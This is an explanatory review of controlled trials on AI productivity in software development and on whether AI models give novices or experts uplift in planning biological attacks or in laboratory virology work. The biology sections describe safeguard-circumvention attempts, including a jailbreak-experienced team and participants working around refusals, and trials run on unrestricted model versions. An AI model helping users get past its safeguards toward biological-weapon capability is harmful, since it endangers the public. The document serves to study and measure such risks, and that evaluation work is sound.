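In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers AI coding agents that run in a text terminal. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). They already had AI autocomplete and a chatbot, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools, not over working without AI.

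A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without leaving a public trace. It measured commits, the small batches of changes that developers save as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. The increase was about 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work unattended. Adopting two non-AI tools had very little effect, so the gains probably don't come just from people trying new tools when they are busy.

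Less active developers gained more in percentage terms, but this is only weak evidence that AI narrows the skill gap. Activity is a poor measure of skill, because an expert who contributes once a month counts as less active. The less active developers also started from a lower base, so their larger percentage gain could still mean fewer extra commits.

### Autocomplete at three companies

The main randomised comparison of junior and senior developers tested a much older tool, GitHub Copilot when it was an autocomplete tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers Copilot before their colleagues got it.

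Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an average gain of about 6% to 46%.

The estimate is imprecise partly because many developers ignored the invitation to use Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised this to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with an invitation completed about 4% more pull requests than those without one. If the invitation only affected people who went on to use Copilot, dividing that 4% by the difference in use between the two groups gives the users' gain. The result is about 22%, but the division also magnifies any chance difference between the groups. Neither figure was statistically significant. For the main estimate, Cui and colleagues used a longer period and gave more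 weight to weeks when use differed most.

Only Microsoft provided data on seniority. The table gives the estimated increases among developers who used Copilot. A build is an attempt to turn code into a working program.

| Microsoft developers | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| Longer time at the company | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Junior level | 40% | 21% | 29% |
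| Senior level | 7% | 16% | 13% |

Less experienced developers gained more from Copilot on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Their pull requests rose by an estimated 40%, compared with 7% for more experienced developers. If Copilot helped both groups equally, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 13% of the time. The estimates also count anyone who ever tried Copilot as a user, and long-serving developers were more likely to stop using it after a month or so, which may have lowered their figures.

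The gap between juniors and seniors was statistically clear when Cui and colleagues compared everyone invited to use Copilot with everyone not invited, whether or not they used it. Pull requests rose 13% among juniors and fell 8% among seniors. Some of this gap reflects differences in how many people accepted the invitation and how much they used Copilot. But low uptake alone would leave the seniors' figure near zero, so Copilot may have slowed some of them down, or the fall may be due to chance.

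These groups are also closer in skill than "junior" and "senior" suggest. The cutoff for time at the company was between two and four years, and a newcomer to Microsoft could have had a long career elsewhere. All of the participants were employed as developers, so the trial provides little evidence about people who cannot program.

### Experienced developers in their own code

A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects for the trial, which they describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

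The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Each developer therefore worked under both conditions, and nobody could make AI look productive by splitting a task into several afterwards. The developers received $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

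Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they were not simply bad at estimating time. Some said AI made the work less effortful, which may have made it feel faster. A survey that asks people how much AI helps them could be wrong about even the direction of the effect. A survey comparing juniors with seniors would also be skewed if one group overestimated its gains more than the other.

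Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

Becker and colleagues think the developers were slowed down partly because they knew their own projects so well. Someone who already knows what to change and in which file gains little from a suggestion, but still has to explain the problem and check the answer. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew better, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked. The researchers caution that 16 people are too few to settle such questions. The trial had no junior developers, so it cannot show that juniors would have gained more from the same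 tools.

### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect. The estimate for the original group reversed direction, from 19% more time in the earlier trial to 18% less, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming research, describes it as essentially unchanged.

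METR considers the new estimates unreliable because the people who valued AI most were avoiding the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put others off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

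METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current agents, but METR has no reliable figure to replace it.

### AI-written code on GitHub

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026) found that newcomers used AI more but experienced developers benefited more. The study was observational and covered more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 GitHub users between 2019 and 2024. To estimate how much of each developer's work came from AI, the researchers trained a classifier on human and AI versions of the same functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. The human versions were written in 2018, before capable models existed. To produce the AI versions, one language model described each function in English and another wrote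 a new function from the description.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' new Python functions. The share was 37% among people who had just joined GitHub and 27% among the most experienced. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) compared each developer's output across quarters and found that moving from no AI use to the 29% average was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among senior developers. Early-career developers had no statistically significant gain. The researchers suggest that senior developers can understand AI's code faster and are better at spotting its mistakes.

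Because the study compares developers with themselves, fixed differences in talent or motivation cannot explain the result. But a new job or project could increase both a developer's AI use and their commits. The classifier's mistakes probably make the estimated gains too small. The study found no significant gain among early-career developers, but AI may still have helped them.

### Reconciling the results

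Cui et al. and Daniotti et al. mostly studied the period before agents became common, so newer tools can't explain why they disagree. Both estimate fairly modest gains for seniors, so they differ mainly over juniors. Juniors at Microsoft get work of suitable difficulty and have colleagues who review it, while beginners on GitHub may have neither. Those beginners may also be using AI to learn, which need not produce more commits. Chance could also explain part of the disagreement, given how uncertain the Microsoft results are.

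Familiarity with the code helps explain why METR's first trial found a slowdown when the company trials had found gains. A Microsoft developer who has recently joined a team has to work out how unfamiliar code fits together, whereas METR's developers already knew how theirs did. Familiarity is different from general programming skill, so a senior developer who moves to an unfamiliar project might benefit as much as a junior. Becker and colleagues consider large gains in unfamiliar code consistent with their results.

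METR's second trial fits this explanation less well. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, where AI should have helped more. Their estimated gain was smaller than the original developers', though the estimates are too uncertain to conclude much from the difference. Epoch AI, a research institute, looked at engineers working on Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These engineers presumably know their code well, which suggests that familiarity no longer prevents large gains. But AI models estimated the hours, and there was no control group.

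The work of checking AI's code can also fall on different people. In METR's trial, the developers checked the output themselves, and their time included any changes that reviewers asked for. At a company, a junior may submit more code while a senior colleague spends longer reviewing it. A count of the junior's pull requests would include the extra code but not the extra review time. *Vibe Coding* describes data from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

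Agents can also leave developers with a poorer understanding of code they will later have to check or change. In an experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), people finished an initial task more easily with an agent but understood the resulting code less well, so the agent's help did not prepare them to extend the code without it. Those who pasted in prompts and automatically accepted edits tended to understand less.

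The size of the gain depends heavily on what researchers measure. METR timed fixed tasks, Cui and colleagues mainly counted pull requests, and Daniotti and colleagues counted commits. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside developers increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases (packaged versions of a program) by only 20%. People still have to review code and decide what to release, so writing code faster moves the delay to those stages. If review and release depend on senior staff, a tool could greatly increase the code that juniors write without adding much finished software.

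Claims about AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, researchers' output has still more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

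The move from autocomplete to agents may also change who benefits. Autocomplete supplies the next few lines, which a senior developer could often write without help. An agent can take on a whole task, so the developer spends more time describing what is needed and judging the result. Experience helps with both, which could explain why seniors at companies using Cursor accepted more code from agents but juniors accepted more from autocomplete. As agents become more reliable, they should need less checking, and seniors may lose part of that advantage.

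## Early attack-planning trials by RAND and OpenAI

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled trial of whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found that teams with a chatbot planned no better than teams with the internet alone. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reported small gains from GPT-4, larger for biology experts than for students.

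The second result appears to show AI helping experts more than students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4, and neither group's gain was statistically significant by the study's test. Both trials used 2023 models that are long out of date, so they are more useful today as lessons in method than as evidence about AI.

### RAND's planning exercise

RAND's main comparison involved 12 teams of three researchers. Mouton and colleagues wanted each team to have a strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with language model experience. They wrote four scenarios, each describing a malicious group (such as a doomsday cult or a private military company), its aims and its resources. Four teams, one per scenario, had only the internet. The other eight also had a language model, with one team per scenario using what the researchers call model A and one using model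 B.

The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per member, and did no laboratory work. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and scored the plans again. The overall viability score is the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores, so a serious weakness in either pulls it down. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, compared with 3 for a plan that scores 3 on both.

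| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | Model A | Model B | Both models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 |
| Overall viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on viability. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the other differences in the table was statistically significant either, and the experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

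Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models available in summer 2023. The scores alone cannot support such a firm conclusion, because by the researchers' own estimate the trial could only have detected a change of about one point or more. They also read the chat logs and found no answer that gave a team a meaningful advantage over using the internet. They acknowledge that their results do not disprove the risk.

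### Less and more experienced teams

Three extra teams, all with access to a model, worked on one of the four scenarios. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. One of these scored 2.12 with model A and the other scored 1.25 with model B, the third-lowest and lowest scores of all 15 teams. The main teams in the same scenario scored 2.37 with model A, 3.24 with model B, and 3.57 with the internet alone.

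The models did not bring these inexperienced teams up to the level of a better-qualified team with a search engine. But every inexperienced team had a model, so we can't tell how much the models helped them. Without AI they might have done worse, or better because they wouldn't have wasted time on it.

The third extra team had a lot of experience with language models, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but none in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of any team, but only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would lower its score to about 4.7, behind one of the main teams, which scored 5.11.

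AI does not seem to explain this team's success. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and conversations with its members that the team did well because it read the scientific literature carefully, and that its jailbreaking skill made no difference. The best-scoring plan came from people who would count as novices in biology. The researchers also concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. These differences between teams make the main comparison less reliable, since one unusually good or bad team could noticeably change an average of only four teams.

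### How refusals affected the teams

Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, especially about biology, so its users went back to searching the internet. One team said the model was hard to use even as a research assistant. This may be why teams with model A had viability scores similar to those of teams without a model.

Model B was more willing to discuss the subject, but it still slowed people down. One team said it sometimes took four or five attempts to get an answer. The model also gave useful information in small pieces, and some teams spent time checking its accuracy. Another team said it had got the information it needed from model B, but its plan received the lowest score of the 12 main teams. As with METR's software developers, users' impressions were a poor guide to how much AI had helped.

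The trial therefore measured how much help people could get from models with their safeguards on. The researchers did not test any models without safeguards. Because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses, the results cannot show how much the same models would have helped with safeguards off.

### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks involved different biological agents so that nobody would learn how to make a specific weapon.

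Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. It had also worked on the RAND trial and supplied 18 of its participants, so the two studies were not fully independent. The expert graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored answers out of ten for accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and for completeness (whether they included the details needed to carry out those steps).

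| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 did not make either group faster, and participants who had it found the tasks about as hard as those who did not. Graders rated originality low in all groups. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts with only the internet, although the experts appeared to gain more from GPT-4 overall.

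The completeness gains may partly reflect longer answers. OpenAI notes that language models tend to write detailed answers, whereas people searching the internet don't always record everything they find. A participant could therefore score higher with GPT-4 without finding more information.

### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI tested the effect of GPT-4 separately for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, making 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% cut-off, two or three of them would be expected to look significant even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons, lowering it from 5% to 0.1%. None of the differences met the corrected cut-off.

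According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. The footnote is unclear about whether this applies to the experts alone or to both groups.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was a mistake. In his view, such corrections make sense when researchers search through many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis, but this trial was obviously meant to find out whether access to the model made people more accurate. He would have used a single test of overall accuracy. He also pointed out that with only 25 people in each group, a result that misses the significance cut-off does not show there was no effect.

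OpenAI had raised a similar concern, writing that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, but that a false negative may be worse in a study meant to give early warning of danger. Although the results were not statistically significant, OpenAI interpreted them as a sign that an unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats.

Marcus's main objection is convincing, because correcting for 50 comparisons makes it very hard for a small trial to detect a modest average gain. But accuracy was only one of five measures, and singling it out after seeing the results would bring back some of the risk of a false positive. A fair test would have required naming overall accuracy as the main outcome in advance.

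Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, which he compared to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to have stronger experts, it would probably have led on every task. He also noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 did without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five high scorers would still end up in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

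Showing that experts gained something is also easier than showing that they gained more than students. The two accuracy gains differ by 0.63 points, and neither OpenAI nor Marcus reports a test of that difference. For a single uncorrected test, a gain usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. If the experts' gain just met that threshold and the students' gain was equally uncertain, the difference between them would be only about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

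### Two versions of GPT-4

The second problem, which a much larger trial could not have fixed, is that the experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which had safeguards. OpenAI limited the unrestricted version to the experts for security reasons, and had them work under supervision at a secure site without their phones.

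The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology, because their unrestricted model was more helpful, or both. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have needed to give some students the unrestricted version or some experts the standard one.

OpenAI observed that participants with the standard model spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A check using GPT-4 found a smaller difference, with 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. Only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time, so these problems rarely stopped people from finishing, but they may have led to worse answers.

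The two versions also differed in ways unrelated to refusals. In one example, the unrestricted version listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10. It was also more likely to cite sources, though it made some of them up. Longer lists could have raised the experts' completeness scores even if the experts' knowledge of biology had made no difference.

Experience with AI, on the other hand, may have favored the students. About half of them used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no link between this experience and accuracy, but the trial was too small to rule one out. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the students with the experts because the students were older (with a median age of 25) and better educated than it had expected.

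OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a later trial in which the company randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only version of GPT-4o. This design lets researchers compare experts and novices using the same model.

### Comparing the two trials

The RAND and OpenAI results conflict less than they seem to. The scoring systems differ, but an effect about as large as the 0.88-point accuracy gain among OpenAI's experts would have been slightly too small for RAND to detect reliably. The tasks were also very different, since OpenAI's participants answered specific questions in about 20 to 30 minutes each, while RAND's teams had seven weeks to produce a complete plan. In that time, a team could probably use ordinary searches to find much of the information a model would have provided.

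OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample and different tasks and scoring might explain why it saw a possible benefit when RAND did not. If the unrestricted model was the main reason, both trials are better evidence about safeguards than about expertise.

Summaries of the trials often leave out these differences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, says that studies comparing AI with the internet found a "non-significant increase in risk", although RAND estimated a small decrease. Its table lists the model in the OpenAI trial as GPT-4, without mentioning that the experts had a different version.

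*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding before a trial who counts as a non-expert, what the plans must cover and how large an improvement would matter, to avoid arguments about what counts as a meaningful result. Its own study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning included only non-experts and confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. The more recent evidence on experts comes from trials with PhD biologists, such as Anthropic's.

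Models have also improved a great deal since 2023. OpenAI decided to treat its GPT-5 reasoning model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework. In 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this newer model scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. RAND's finding that models added nothing to an internet search is therefore a poor guide to what current models could contribute.

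## Biology novices on the computer and in the laboratory

In two trials that appeared in February 2026, biology novices used similar AI models from 2025, with very different results. On the computer, novices with AI answered far more questions correctly than novices with only the internet. In the laboratory, very few novices completed the main tasks, and AI made no clear difference to how many did. Neither trial gave AI to experts, so we can't tell whether novices gain more than experts do.

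### Eight sets of digital tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to both research and misuse. Six sets were written questions, such as why a virology experiment had failed, and the other two were longer design and programming exercises. Novices had up to an hour and a half for most written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Those with AI could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

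The 47 novices with technical backgrounds did the longer exercises, usually one each, either with or without AI. The other ten novices answered all the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Alternating compares each person with themselves, so a few unusually able participants can't distort the result much. But six of the eight sets depend on just ten people. Some of the 57 participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of AI than most novices would.

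With AI, novices' odds of a correct answer rose 4.16-fold (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so they still got more than four out of five answers wrong. From the same starting accuracy, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of roughly 12% to 27%.

Novices with AI outscored the control group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology design exercise, on which they scored 53% and the control group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone doing this exercise received the most important scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the relevant research. If so, AI might help experts less on such tasks, since they often know where to look. However, the researchers mistakenly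 left part of the task out of the instructions, which makes this result harder to interpret.

### Novices, experts and models alone

Novices with AI outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On questions about handling human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts scored higher on molecular biology, at 33% compared with 25% for novices with AI.

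The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Extra time alone can't explain the novices' success, because novices without AI had the same extra time and did much worse than the experts. But the experts might have scored higher with an hour and a half.

The experts also had no AI. They scored 31% on the pathogen questions without it, and would have needed to score 62% with it to match the novices' gain of 31 percentage points.

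Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On molecular biology, a model alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a broader test of biology research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. This is weak evidence that the novices improved on what the models could do alone, because the result covers only 18 questions and a few participants had found questions from the test online.

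Many novices would therefore have done better by handing in a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deference had the opposite effect in the consulting experiment, where GPT-4 led people to the wrong answer on the brand case. Copying works when the model is usually right, and it requires little knowledge of the subject.

The trial's finding on safeguards is less certain than its abstract suggests. The abstract states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This figure is the share whose written comments showed no sign of such difficulty, not the share who said they had none. The classifications may also be unreliable, because the AI annotators that helped make them recorded AI refusals for 22% of control participants, who were not supposed to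 be using AI.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report a trial run by Active Site, a research nonprofit. From June to August 2025, 153 people attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological fields and about a third from other scientific or technical fields. Many were therefore closer to technical non-specialists than to complete beginners.

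After everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests.

The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

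| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| Full core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The closest to significance was for growing cells, where chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large for the AI group about 6% of the time.

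Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group grew cells successfully, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be fully comparable. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. AI probably helped people grow cells, but the evidence is not strong.

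### The effect of so few people finishing

Only nine people finished the core sequence, too few for the trial to measure AI's effect on it precisely. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The researchers calculated that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

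After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues analyzed all five tasks together in a Bayesian model. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so results from tasks that many people completed also inform the estimates for tasks that few completed. They also allowed for differences in ability between participants.

People with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32, although the AI group's observed completion rate was only 0.79 times the internet group's. The estimate is higher because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks.

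These results make a very large benefit unlikely for these people and models, but a small harm is still possible. The comparable ratio of success rates in the digital trial was about 3.5, much larger than in the laboratory.

Participants with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. Active Site's own summary gives the figure as 16 of 17. The exception in both counts was the final step of assembling DNA.

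This pattern is weaker evidence than 21 independent wins would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A group that started more tasks could therefore lead at many steps. A separate analysis reduces this problem by counting only the furthest step each person reached. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

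With more time, some of these people might have built on their lead and finished the task, while others might have stayed stuck at a step where the AI was no help.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of making predictions) predicted that 12% of participants with the internet alone and 27% of those with AI would complete the core sequence. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed 19% and 40%.

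Forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but the AI group finished 1.4 points behind. They also expected nearly twice as many people to succeed without AI as actually did.

One reason for the high forecasts may have been AI's performance on written tests. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by a member of the trial team. According to the post, the trial led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The team member also values the trial for showing how rarely novices succeed without AI. If a newer model raised completion by 15 points from the trial's 6.6% baseline, more than three times as many novices would finish.

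### How the laboratory participants used AI

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used the models. 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model identify a problem. Heavy users were not detectably better at growing cells than light users, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which could have hidden a benefit from using AI.

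Participants spent more time with the AI models than with any single website. But both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource, including each individual model. A video can show things that are hard to describe in text, such as how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups found the work about equally frustrating and demanding, so the AI users' growing doubt probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks.

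The chat records suggest why AI helped with some tasks more than others. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but to assemble DNA they needed the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, and it often got these wrong. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no quicker to request the right ones.

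The AI group had its largest lead in growing cells, which requires careful handling and a trained eye. It finished slightly behind in assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right components and so seems better suited to a computer. These results complicate the idea that AI can help with knowledge but not with practical skill. In this trial, wrong answers from the models may have mattered as much as participants' poor manual skill.

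### Differences among the novices

Hong and colleagues also examined whether AI helped some novices more than others, using only the cell-growing task because too few people completed the other tasks. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.95 times the odds of success in the internet group and 1.84 times in the AI group. Stronger reasoners therefore had about the same advantage with and without AI, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a substantial difference.

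AI appeared to help people with more biology experience slightly less, but this could easily have been chance. Nearly all the participants had little experience, which left a narrow range to compare. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether AI narrows skill gaps, even among novices.

Individual differences seemed to affect who finished. Participants had to grow cells before they could produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and also assembled the DNA had completed the core sequence. Nine people across both groups did so, compared with the about four we would expect if success at the two tasks were unrelated. These people may have been more able or more persistent, or they may have worked faster and had more time left.

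### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. The task may have been too easy, which is the opposite of the problem in the larger trial.

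On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI and one person without it succeeded. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but the successes it describes across the two attempts add up to two.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what novices could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making a future test harder by limiting the time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. These changes would test whether AI helps novices both follow instructions and work out what has gone wrong.

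The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people worked. In an early version, participants used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed not to make this mistake, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the experiment.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported better results for novices, which are also more worrying for security. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that models were much more helpful than PhD-level experts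 at troubleshooting experiments.

These findings are compatible with the Massachusetts results. The fivefold figure is for writing a plan, and a novice may be unable to carry out a plan that a specialist would consider sound. The finding that novices "can succeed" with AI shows only that success is possible, and five people in Active Site's trial succeeded without AI. Hong and colleagues list the institute's work among laboratory studies that were very small, short or both.

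### Why the laboratory differs from the screen

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people usually gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can explain how to measure a tiny amount of liquid, but the user still has to do it accurately. In Active Site's trial, participants who succeeded at this typically needed eight attempts without AI and five with it, so AI seems to have reduced the amount of practice they needed but not eliminated it.

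A beginner also has to notice mistakes. A wrong answer on a written test affects only one question, but an unnoticed mistake in a laboratory can spoil everything that follows, and the person may not discover it for days. Novices are ill-equipped to catch such mistakes, even when they feel confident. In the digital trial, people with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. That was better than the control group's 35%, but it would be a poor basis for continuing a long experiment.

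Asking for help is also harder in a laboratory. A written question already identifies the problem and often includes the technical terms needed to search for an answer. A novice looking at a failed experiment may not know which details matter, what to photograph or whether the result is unusual. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason a model can do well on questions written by experts but still be of limited use to a beginner. An expert can describe the problem precisely and reject a bad suggestion.

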